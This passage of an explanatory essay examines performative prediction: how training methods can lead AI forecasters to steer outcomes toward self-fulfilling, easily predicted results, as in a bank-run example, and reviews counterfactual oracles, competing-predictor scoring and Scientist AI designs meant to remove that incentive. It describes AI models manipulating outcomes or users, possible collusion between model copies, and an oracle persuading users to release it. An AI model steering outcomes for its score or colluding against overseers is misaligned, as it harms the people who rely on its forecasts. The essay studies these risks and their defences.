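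Performative power measures how much behaviour changes under a given set of actions, whereas the slope of f compares that change with the change in the forecast. In a ranking, the slope can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-point increase in a result's predicted click rate is enough to move it up one place, and that moving up raises its actual click rate by ten percentage points. The actual rate then rises ten times as much as the prediction. The same kind of jump occurs at the bank's cut-off for loans, and bounds that rely on limited sensitivity are of little use for such jumps.

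Often nobody knows whether a model's predictions influence what happens. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for one kind of influence, in which predictions change the mix of cases that a model sees later. For example, if a lender approves a certain type of applicant, more people of that type may apply.

The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern. A lender might label applicants in one income band as good risks and those in the next band as bad risks, then swap the labels after every 1,000 applicants. If predictions influence who applies, the mix of applicants should change in step with the labels. A recession would also change the mix, but probably not on the same timetable.

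Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real datasets with known influence of this kind, so they tried the test on simulated data and on three real datasets with artificial influence added. On the loan and water quality datasets, the test detected all but the weakest influence almost every time. It failed on a dataset of credit card transactions, in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. When there was no influence, the test gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. They describe this rate as low, although they had set the significance threshold at 1%. The test also doesn't measure how strong the influence is, and it requires the lender to misclassify some applicants on purpose.

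Ordinary monitoring can miss influence that makes a model more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried a standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's error rate increases. It never detected the influence, because the feedback in their simulations did not increase errors and could reduce them. The detector would miss an expert who steers outcomes to improve her score for the same reason.

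Another standard detector, which monitors the cases instead of the errors, did detect the changes when paired with a model whose predictions caused them. But it can't distinguish them from changes with other causes.

When Gower-Winter and colleagues let a simple classifier handle some of the cases alongside the checkerboard, their test detected influence less often, because the classifier soon pushed the mix of cases to a point where it stopped changing. They compare this point to a performatively stable state and conclude that a test has to find the influence before the model reaches such a state.

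## Which predictor AI training produces

The expert in the last section knew how outcomes would respond to her report and chose the report with the best expected score. An AI model may never make such a choice. Its forecasts depend on parameters that a training algorithm has adjusted, and the algorithm may or may not account for a forecast's effect on the outcome.

So training for accuracy doesn't by itself determine which kind of predictor a model becomes. The same Brier loss can lead to a fixed point under one training procedure and to the performatively optimal forecast under another. The result depends on whose forecasts influenced the outcomes in the training data, and on whether the procedure gives a forecast credit for changing outcomes.

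In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The text existed before the model made any predictions, so every version of the model faces the same data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes a fixed data distribution, which predictions can't alter, as the usual assumption of supervised learning. When the distribution is fixed, the stable predictor and the optimal predictor are the same, so we can't tell from a low loss which of them the model would resemble if its predictions began to have effects.

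Over several generations, models do affect the training data, because people publish text that AI has written or influenced and developers train later models on it. This is a slow form of repeated retraining.

### Updating on each outcome

Suppose the newspaper from the bank run example trains its AI while publishing the forecasts. After each forecast p, the newspaper waits for the outcome y, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. It then moves the forecast in the direction that would have improved the score on that outcome. With the Brier loss, the update is proportional to 2(y − p). The average update over the outcomes that follow a forecast of p is proportional to 2(f(p) − p), which is the learning term from the last section without the steering term.

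The forecast helped to determine y, but the update treats y as fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after a machine learning command that passes a number on unchanged but sets its rate of change to zero. The newspaper doesn't need the command, because its software has no formula for how depositors react. If the newspaper trained the AI on a simulation of depositors written in the same software, the gradient could include their reactions unless a programmer excluded them.

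In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the slope of f at a fixed point is below 1, small updates of this kind, averaged over outcomes, converge to that point when they start near it. The bank run has two such fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9.

They also relate accurate forecasts to regret, a standard measure of performance in online learning. They compare the forecaster's accumulated score with that of a rival who faces the same outcomes but knows the probability that each of her forecasts has produced. Under mild conditions, the forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average score she loses through her errors does too. In the bank run, a forecaster who always announces 1 has an average regret of 0.003, the square of her error of 0.054, while one who always announces 0.1 has no regret.

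Jagadeesan and colleagues define regret differently, scoring each rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced. By their measure, always announcing 1 has no regret, while always announcing 0.1 has an average regret of 0.036. An algorithm guaranteed to have "no regret" could therefore lead to either kind of predictor, depending on how regret is defined.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. One common method, the policy gradient, has the model draw its forecast at random from a range around its current one. The newspaper publishes that forecast and waits for the outcome. If the reward is higher than usual, training makes the forecast more likely in future. The method needs no formula for how depositors behave, because the rewards already reflect how the forecasts affect their behavior.

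Suppose the AI currently forecasts 0.55, which makes the chance of a bank run 0.538. If that chance stayed fixed, 0.54 would be a better forecast than 0.56, so a stop-gradient update moves the forecast down. But the expected loss is 0.2495 if the newspaper publishes 0.54 and 0.2475 if it publishes 0.56, because publishing the higher forecast makes a run more likely and the outcome a little easier to predict. A policy gradient therefore moves the forecast up.

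The next table shows the two parts of the update separately for various forecasts. A positive number raises the forecast and a negative one lowers it.

| Forecast | Learning term | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.320 | −0.320 |
| 0.30 | −0.108 | −0.400 | −0.508 |
| 0.50 | −0.048 | 0 | −0.048 |
| 0.55 | −0.024 | 0.124 | 0.101 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
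| 1.00 | −0.108 | 0.265 | 0.157 |

With a step size of 0.5, stop-gradient updates take the forecast from 0.55 to 0.538, 0.523 and 0.505, and eventually to 0.10. Full-gradient updates take it to 0.600, 0.723, 0.986 and then 1.00. Although the two newspapers start with the same forecast and use the same loss, the first one's bank would probably survive and the second one's would almost certainly fail.

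The full gradient finds the best forecast only among those it can reach by steady improvement. From a start of 0.50, it would lead down to about 0.03, which scores better than nearby forecasts but worse than 1. Treutlein and Hudson describe a method that avoids this limitation. The AI tries forecasts at random across the whole range, learns the average score that follows each one, and then makes the forecast with the best average. In the bank run, this method would lead to 1 from any start.

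Steering may be hard to learn, however, because outcomes are noisy. By the usual standards for a statistical test, the newspaper would need to publish 0.54 and 0.56 about 10,000 times each to tell that 0.56 scores better. Comparing 0.5 with 0.6 would take about 750 trials of each. A model that makes few public forecasts, or varies them only slightly, might never learn to steer, even if steering would earn more reward.

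### Choosing among trained models

Developers often train several models, or one model with several settings, and keep the best. If they compare the candidates on a fixed set of past cases, steering can't improve a candidate's score. But if they deploy each candidate and compare accumulated losses, a candidate can score better by making the outcomes it predicts more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson point out that selecting models this way can favour steering even if every candidate learns by stop-gradient updates.

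Suppose one newspaper retrains its AI each round, and another does the same but has a bug in its AI that adds 0.1 to every retrained forecast, up to a maximum of 1. Both AIs start with a forecast of 0.55. The first AI's forecasts approach 0.10, with an expected loss of 0.09. The second AI's forecasts reach 1 in five rounds, after which its expected loss is 0.054. For events that don't respond to forecasts, the bug would raise the expected loss by up to 0.01. But a publisher who owned both newspapers and judged the AIs by their records on bank runs would keep the AI with the bug.

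In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection has this effect in practice. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and revealed if the learner would act on it with enough capacity and experience.

In one supervised learning test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each have a mean of zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected loss of 2 per round, while a learner that keeps one prediction just above 0.5 can reduce this to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent did not produce this strategy, because each update used only the current round's loss.

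Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made the dishonest prediction. More frequent replacements also increased failures.

Their other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should have defected. Without population-based training they almost always did, but with it they often cooperated.

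Some agents cooperated even when selection took place after every round, so the obvious explanation, that selection over several rounds rewards investment in the future, doesn't cover every case. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is still benefiting from its last move. Selection can then favour cooperation because cooperating agents tend to have high scores, even though cooperating in this round didn't cause those scores.

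Two further experiments support both explanations. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, without any selection or weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so the rewards it saw for each move mostly came after it had made the same move in the previous round. The evidential theory likewise credits an act with good circumstances that the act indicates but doesn't cause. Avoiding selection among models therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores its influence.

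Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Their simulated users became more interested in topics the recommender showed them, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

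Some of the extra change could have come from better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, and less below it. They had built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such effects but not how large they are on real news sites. The learners were also tiny; the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter.

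Later work has suggested other possible causes, but with little evidence from real systems. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model could learn to steer even if no gradient was run through its effect on outcomes. Besides selection, a model might search among predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might generalise from historical data in an unintended way. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates. In a toy environment, Hudson also found that removing the incentive to steer undid learned steering more slowly and less completely than training designed to counteract it, so a model that has learned to steer may continue for some time after the incentive is gone.

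### How current forecasting models learn

Language models give their forecasts in words, usually after some reasoning, and developers commonly train them to forecast by reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the prices serve as crowd forecasts. For each question, they picked a date before the market's scheduled close, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded it with minus the Brier loss. They trained on each question once, in chronological order.

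This imitates forecasting as events unfold, but all the questions had already been resolved, so the model's forecasts could not change the outcomes. The training method can reward steering, but here the steering term was zero throughout. The crowd's forecast may have affected the outcomes, since anyone could see the price. In that case, the model learned from outcomes that were influenced by the crowd's forecast but not by its own.

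The training can still produce exaggerated forecasts, for a different reason. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a method in which the model makes several forecasts for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. In a version without safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%.

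Dividing by the spread changes the scoring rule. Suppose that an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and that the model's forecasts are all close to 0.9. Slightly higher forecasts gain a little if the event happens and lose about nine times as much if it doesn't. Without the division, the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, so the forecasts fall towards 0.8. The division makes the gains and losses equal in size, and since gains are four times as common, the forecasts rise towards 1. The rule then behaves like the absolute distance, which isn't strictly proper.

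*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Such forecasts are not good evidence of steering, because they also appear where steering is impossible.

More recent systems gather their own evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, again with GRPO and a Brier reward. The model searched the web, read pages and looked up financial data. Filters restricted it to information published before each question's cut-off date. Training improved its calibration by 30–40% and reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The questions' outcomes were again fixed in advance.

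Some training now uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a system called FutureWorld in which a model researches such an event and receives its reward once the outcome is known. The forecast comes before the outcome, so it could in principle affect the outcome. If nobody outside the project sees the forecast or acts on it, it is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense and has no effect. But if the developers published the forecasts or traded on them, the same training method could begin to reward steering the outcome, without any change to the code.

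The incentive to steer would then depend largely on how the training method compares rewards. With GRPO, the newspaper might draw eight forecasts from its AI, publish one, and score all eight on what happened to the bank. If the forecasts are similar, an outcome that is easier to predict raises all eight rewards by nearly the same amount, so subtracting the group's average reward removes most of the incentive. A method that compares each reward with a baseline learned from earlier questions would leave the incentive in place.

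The quality of AI forecasts also matters because people are more likely to act on forecasts when the forecaster has a good record, which makes outcomes more sensitive to them. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later questions. Their best model had a Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. No model matched the market, but o1 and the 14-billion-parameter model that Turtel and colleagues trained are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how the best AI systems of late 2026 compare with human forecasters.

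Afifi and colleagues' result is newer, but it compares AI models with one another. Their model had a loss of 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is too small to show which model is better. If the score is defined in the usual way, always answering 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, so neither model beat that strategy. Another model was trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news stories, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that nobody has yet tested whether that model's skill carries over to expert tournaments or to betting real money.

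### When forecasts begin to have effects

Suppose that a model learned from records of banks whose risks nobody had ever forecast in public, and that for one particular bank these records support a forecast of 0.3. A newspaper then starts to publish the model's forecasts, and depositors respond as in the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues. The model could treat its own influence in at least three ways:

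| How the model treats its influence | Forecast | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.3 | 0.246 |
| Looks for a forecast that will be correct | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | Same as the forecast |
| Looks for the forecast with the best expected score | 1 | 0.946 |

All three kinds of model could have made the same forecasts on the old records, and so had the same losses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) makes this point about language models. A model had no incentive to learn to account for the effects of its own predictions, because they never influenced its historical training data, and no incentive to learn to ignore those effects, because the data contain no cases in which its predictions should have had an effect and didn't. The data probably include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and a model could learn to do the same.

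Good performance in training doesn't settle such questions in general. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites experiments in which language models and reinforcement learning agents pursued different goals in new environments, even after being trained to perfect accuracy in the old ones.

Treutlein and Hudson think training on historical data could produce a model with a stop-gradient in its reasoning. It would never learn to choose predictions for their effects, because doing so never helped during training. If it later realised its forecast affected the outcome, it would be in the oracle game described earlier and could settle only on a fixed point. They caution that even a training process with the right incentives may produce a model that optimises something else in new situations.

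Hubinger and colleagues are more worried. They argue that even a model that optimises only for the accuracy of its current prediction would have an incentive to look for a fixed point at which the outcome is close to certain, or for a nearby forecast that makes the outcome even easier to predict. They think it is plausible that models will optimise for accuracy, and that this would be dangerous, but they don't claim that models generally will. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a share price will fall, its users sell, and the price falls. People might bring about this outcome even if they dislike it, because anyone who expects the price to fall is better off selling. Where people could reject an unwelcome forecast, the model would have an incentive to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to them.

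Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored the same question in a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. Much of the debate over the story is about whether the machine would recognise itself in its model of the world. On one view, it might know that a box in the office makes influential predictions without identifying that box as itself. While working out its answer, it wouldn't know what the box was about to announce, so it couldn't choose the answer for its effects.

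The opposing argument is that training favours simple models. A machine that had to predict its own outputs would need a description of how it makes predictions, and storing that description separately from the machinery that makes the predictions would be wasteful. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and would thereby identify the box with itself. Defenders of the first view reply that most training data contain nothing about the model in training, so there is no duplicate to eliminate. This reply is weaker for language models, because their training text includes a lot about language models, though mostly earlier ones.

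A machine may also reach the worse fixed point without a detailed model of itself. Suppose it has learned only the rough generalisation that the box, which is the machine itself, makes gloomy forecasts that come true. When someone asks about the bank, it predicts that the box will announce a high risk, that depositors will panic, and that the bank will probably fail. It therefore announces 0.9 and is right. Acting on this belief about its own behaviour made the belief true, without the machine comparing scores or simulating itself.

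No one appears to have published a test of whether current language models, after training on resolved questions, make honest or steering forecasts once their forecasts have effects. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In nine evaluations, language models' accounts of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general, and the largest models were not detectably better. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions only narrowly. Each round of training also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, much as retraining does when a bank's forecasts change its borrowers.

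A model with poor self-knowledge might be less likely to anticipate its influence unprompted. But if it reasons in writing, it could still write down a possible forecast, work out how readers would respond, and try another. A simple experiment would be to give a model the bank run function, tell it that its forecast will be published, and see whether it answers 0.1, 0.9 or 1. If the prompt also included an instruction to minimise Brier loss, an answer of 1 might show only that the model had followed that instruction. It would be more informative to ask for an ordinary forecast, without pointing out that readers will act on it, and vary how strongly they respond.

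## Designs meant to remove the incentive to steer outcomes

Developers can change how a predictor is rewarded for its forecasts so that influencing the outcome no longer increases its reward. An exponential scoring rule leaves the incentive to steer outcomes in place and only makes the resulting error small. Several other proposals aim to remove the incentive altogether.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

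*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, an AI that could persuade its users to release it from confinement. The paper's counterfactual oracle answers every question, but with a small probability an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. After an erasure, an automated judge waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

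The oracle can therefore be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't change the outcome. The probability of the event then doesn't depend on the report, as the definition of strict propriety requires, so the oracle does best to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its report.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, scoring it only on forecasts that nobody read. A company that would make a profit of u without a public forecast makes 0.7u + 0.6p after a public forecast of p. If u is 6, the network learns to forecast 6, but the company makes 7.8 when that forecast is public. The forecast of 6 is therefore neither stable nor optimal. A public forecast of 10.5 would be both, because chance plays no part in these profits and the company would make exactly 10.5. The network's error on unread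 forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. By the formula, the mean squared error on public forecasts levels off at about 19.

Likewise, if the bank has a 0.3 chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle announces 0.3, which is neither a fixed point nor the optimal forecast.

An error of this kind can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want "self-negating prophecies", warnings that lead someone to prevent the danger. The student in the earlier example has a 0.8 chance of graduating with help and 0.4 without it, and the school helps anyone with a forecast below 0.6, so no forecast for this student can be accurate. If the counsellors help nobody when they have no forecast, a counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.4, the student gets help, and the chance of graduating doubles. But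 if they help everybody when they have no forecast, the oracle forecasts 0.8 and the student loses the help. The oracle has no incentive to harm the student in either case, but the effect of its forecast depends on what people would have done without it.

The design also needs a judge that the oracle can't manipulate, and questions that the judge can settle. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

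Erasures also limit how many answers can be scored and used. If they happen 1% of the time, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and nobody can use those 1,000. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. Users then get every answer, but the AI has to work out what would happen if nobody read it, without real erasures to learn from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why the incentive disappears by drawing two linked copies of the world, one for what actually happens and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, which the answer can't affect.

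Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the incentive to steer outcomes in place but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe. They warn against using it for questions where an answer could make an unlikely outcome likely, which rules out using it to predict the bank run.

### Advice on a decision

A forecast often affects the outcome through a single decision. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 0.9 risk of dying without extra care and a 0.2 risk with it. The forecast that minimizes expected Brier loss for such a patient is exactly 0.7, just low enough to deny her the extra care. Its expected loss is 0.13, while any forecast that got her the care would have an expected loss of at least 0.41.

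The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one of her risk with extra care and one of her risk without it. If the forecast affects her only through the unit's decision, a forecast that takes the decision as given has no further effect on her. The unit then chooses the option with the lower risk.

But the unit can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the expert honestly reports 0.2 with care and 0.9 without, the patient gets the care and the expert's expected loss is 0.16. If the expert falsely reports 0.95 with care and still reports 0.9 without, the patient goes without care. The expert's expected loss falls to 0.09, and the unit can't check the 0.95.

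As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure that a single expert has reason to be honest if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Any strictly proper symmetric rule, such as the Brier loss, gives a better expected score when a yes-or-no outcome is more predictable, so the expert gains whenever a lie moves the decision maker to a more predictable option.

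An asymmetric rule can avoid this. For example, the hospital could let the expert choose the treatment and pay the expert for each patient who survives. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that paying the expert in proportion to the decision maker's utility leads to the best choice. However, the decision maker then has to put a number on every outcome they care about, which is easy for survival but hard for most decisions.

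Chen and colleagues' 2011 remedy keeps the symmetric rule and makes the decision partly random. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being taken, then divides the expert's score by the probability of the option she took. Suppose the unit follows the better-looking forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. Randomising alone isn't enough, because the lie would still reduce the expected loss from 0.159 to 0.096. The division multiplies the loss on an option taken 1% of the time by 100, so each option contributes its full expected loss however rarely the unit takes it. The honest report then has an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, compared with 0.81 for the lie.

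The unit would have to deny extra care to one in every hundred of these patients, which would lead to about seven more deaths per thousand. The expert also risks a much larger penalty. If the expert lies, but the unit gives the care anyway and the patient survives, the penalty is about 90 instead of 0.9. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Training a model with very small probabilities also requires very large amounts of data.

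### Two predictors in competition

Hudson proposes asking two predictors and rewarding each with the other's loss minus its own. The unit uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then chooses the option with the lower risk.

| First predictor (risk with care, without) | Second predictor | Decision | First predictor's expected loss | Second predictor's expected loss | First predictor's expected pay |
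|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 | Care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9 | No care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9 | Care | 0.16 | 0.7225 | 0.5625 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1 | No care | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

If both predictors tell the earlier lie, they both have a low loss but earn nothing. Either one could earn 0.5625 by telling the truth, because the unit would see the forecast of 0.2 and give the care. A predictor that understates the risk of going without the care, to discourage the unit from giving it, loses 0.64 to an honest rival.

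This works because the randomness of the outcome adds the same amount to both predictors' expected losses. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels that amount and leaves only the difference between their errors. A second predictor makes this possible with one outcome, whereas the rule that penalized an expert only for error needed at least two independent outcomes.

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes her preferred option and both predictors are honest about it. They can still be wrong about the options she doesn't take, but not by too much, because if one predictor badly misjudged an option, the other could profit by getting her to take it. If she wants reliable forecasts for other options too, she can choose at random among those she finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' remedy, this never requires her to risk taking a terrible option.

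A further theorem shows that a symmetric rule must take this zero-sum form if it makes honesty optimal for every possible set of preferences and always leads to the preferred option. The rule compares each predictor's score with the average of its rivals' scores, and may add an amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric rules, such as rewarding survival.

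The theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea with neural networks that had to learn these probabilities, in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user mostly chose actions with high predicted value. Hudson let the training gradient include the forecast's effect on the user's choice, so that ordinary training would reward steering.

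Ordinary training did produce it. The model became more accurate about whichever action the user took, but its accuracy across all eight actions improved early on and then fell. With competitive training, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the user's results improved for longer and reached a higher level.

Hudson ran the competition in two ways. One trained the model against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model. The dropout version undid learned steering better than removing the incentive did, while the frozen copy worked only about as well as removal. However, the difference between the two competitive versions was not statistically significant. The results held when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score and when more than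 two predictors competed. The user in these tests was always a simple formula.

If the decision maker averages three or more forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to correct a lie that all the others tell. But Hudson shows that when one predictor's lie would keep the decision maker from her preferred option, the other predictors can gain by cooperating to expose it.

Cooperation among all the predictors is more worrying. Their payments always add up to zero, so as a group they neither gain nor lose by lying. Each could still gain by betraying the others. But two copies of one model might expect always to give the same answer. They would then expect a payment of zero whatever they said, and a slight preference about the outcome could determine what they told the hospital.

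The method also assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Hudson gives an example where this can fail, in which a diner asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Describing the options in more detail reduces this problem. She could find the best of 1,000 detailed options in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

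More detail doesn't help when many people read the forecast and nobody is in charge of the decision. Suppose the newspaper from the bank run used two AIs, published the average of their forecasts, and paid each by the difference in losses. If both forecast 0.9, the forecast is honest and neither earns anything. If one switches to 0, the published average falls to 0.45 and the chance of a run falls to about 0.41. The AI that switched is then off by 41 percentage points and the other by 49, so the first earns about 0.06. Paying by the difference removes the incentive to make the outcome predictable, but gives each AI an incentive to make the other's forecast fail. In this example that favors the better outcome, because neither AI could gain by switching if both forecast 0.1. With other numbers, the stable forecasts could be the ones that produce a panic.

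### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that has no stake in outcomes, and the nonprofit LawZero is developing one. The reason, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, is that developers train today's assistants to please people, which teaches them to care about the consequences of what they write.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described the first version of Scientist AI. It would have a world model that proposes causal theories to explain a fixed dataset, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. Training would change only the AI's own parameters, with no feedback from the world. In theory, every question would have one correct probability, so the AI could not choose an answer for its effects.

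The paper acknowledges that performative prediction is a problem for Scientist AI. If several forecasts would each come true once made, even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among them. One way to avoid this is to ask hypothetical questions that assume the answer has no influence. Scientist AI then becomes a kind of counterfactual oracle and has the same drawback: its forecasts are wrong when people act on them.

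*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that treats a published forecast as an intervention and estimates what would follow from it. In the bank run, someone could ask for the probability of a run if the newspaper publishes 0.5, and the correct answer would be 0.476, the value of the response function at 0.5. The question has one correct answer because it specifies the forecast that depositors will see.

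A separate program, called the scaffold, then decides what to publish. It looks for a fixed point, which is a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking the forecast's publication into account. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a low predicted risk of harm. In the bank run example, it would find fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and publish 0.1 if its designers had listed a bank run as a harm.

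A further check, called a guardrail, compares the odds of harm if the system publishes the forecast with the odds if it withholds it. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.3, publishing 0.9 would multiply the odds by 21, so the system would withhold the forecast under any reasonably strict limit.

People still have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, but they make the choice in advance and can inspect it. As with an extra penalty for bank runs, they have to say which outcomes they want to avoid. The advantage over the penalty is that the published forecast can be exactly right.

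If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can choose the forecast that comes closest to matching its own result. For the student, that forecast is 0.60, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, while 0.59 is wrong by 21. The rule would therefore deny the student help because of a one-point difference in error, unless the auditors had given the student's chances some weight.

All this depends on a predictor that doesn't favour particular outcomes when it answers the scaffold's questions. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards a predictor for the consequences of using it. Under their stop-gradient rule, no gradient flows back through a published forecast. The ban also covers selection, so developers may compare versions of the predictor only on fixed data, not on how well they did after release. Later training runs may use what happened after release, but only as ordinary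 observations.

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is a fixed point, as in Bob's leap. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 while forecasting honestly, by publishing 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

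Bengio and colleagues define neutrality by symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the predictor's prior beliefs, swapping them shouldn't change how the predictor treats them. In the example, swapping up and down means that a forecast of 0.75 at 5 requires a forecast of 0.25 at −5. A predictor steering towards 10 fails this test because it would push upwards from both places, but one steering towards 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that the test misses this second case, and leave open how many such symmetries a realistic system would have. They prove that exact Bayesian reasoning is neutral in this sense, but only relative to its prior. If the prior were already certain that the system would publish one particular fixed point, the reasoning would arrive at it and still pass.

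A real predictor only approximates Bayesian reasoning, so a theorem also bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines if the second number exists. The difficulty is showing that the product is small, and neither number can be computed directly in practice.

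They argue that the first is tiny, because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and a guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure does. One mistaken belief about what upsets people could cause thousands of the errors at once. A single published forecast might be enough to cause a bank run, and a forecast of 0.9 would not even be an error.

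Some readers of the 2025 paper objected that it draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, but its argument doesn't cover the safety of such systems.

Another doubt, which Hudson raised in an online comment about pretraining, is whether training only on cases that forecasts can't affect could create incentives that carry over to cases they can affect. Bengio and colleagues propose to stage small situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and to add the results to the training data. They also assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. That assumption might not hold for the bank's depositors, because the predictor would have to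 know how they react to an AI's forecast before they had ever seen one.
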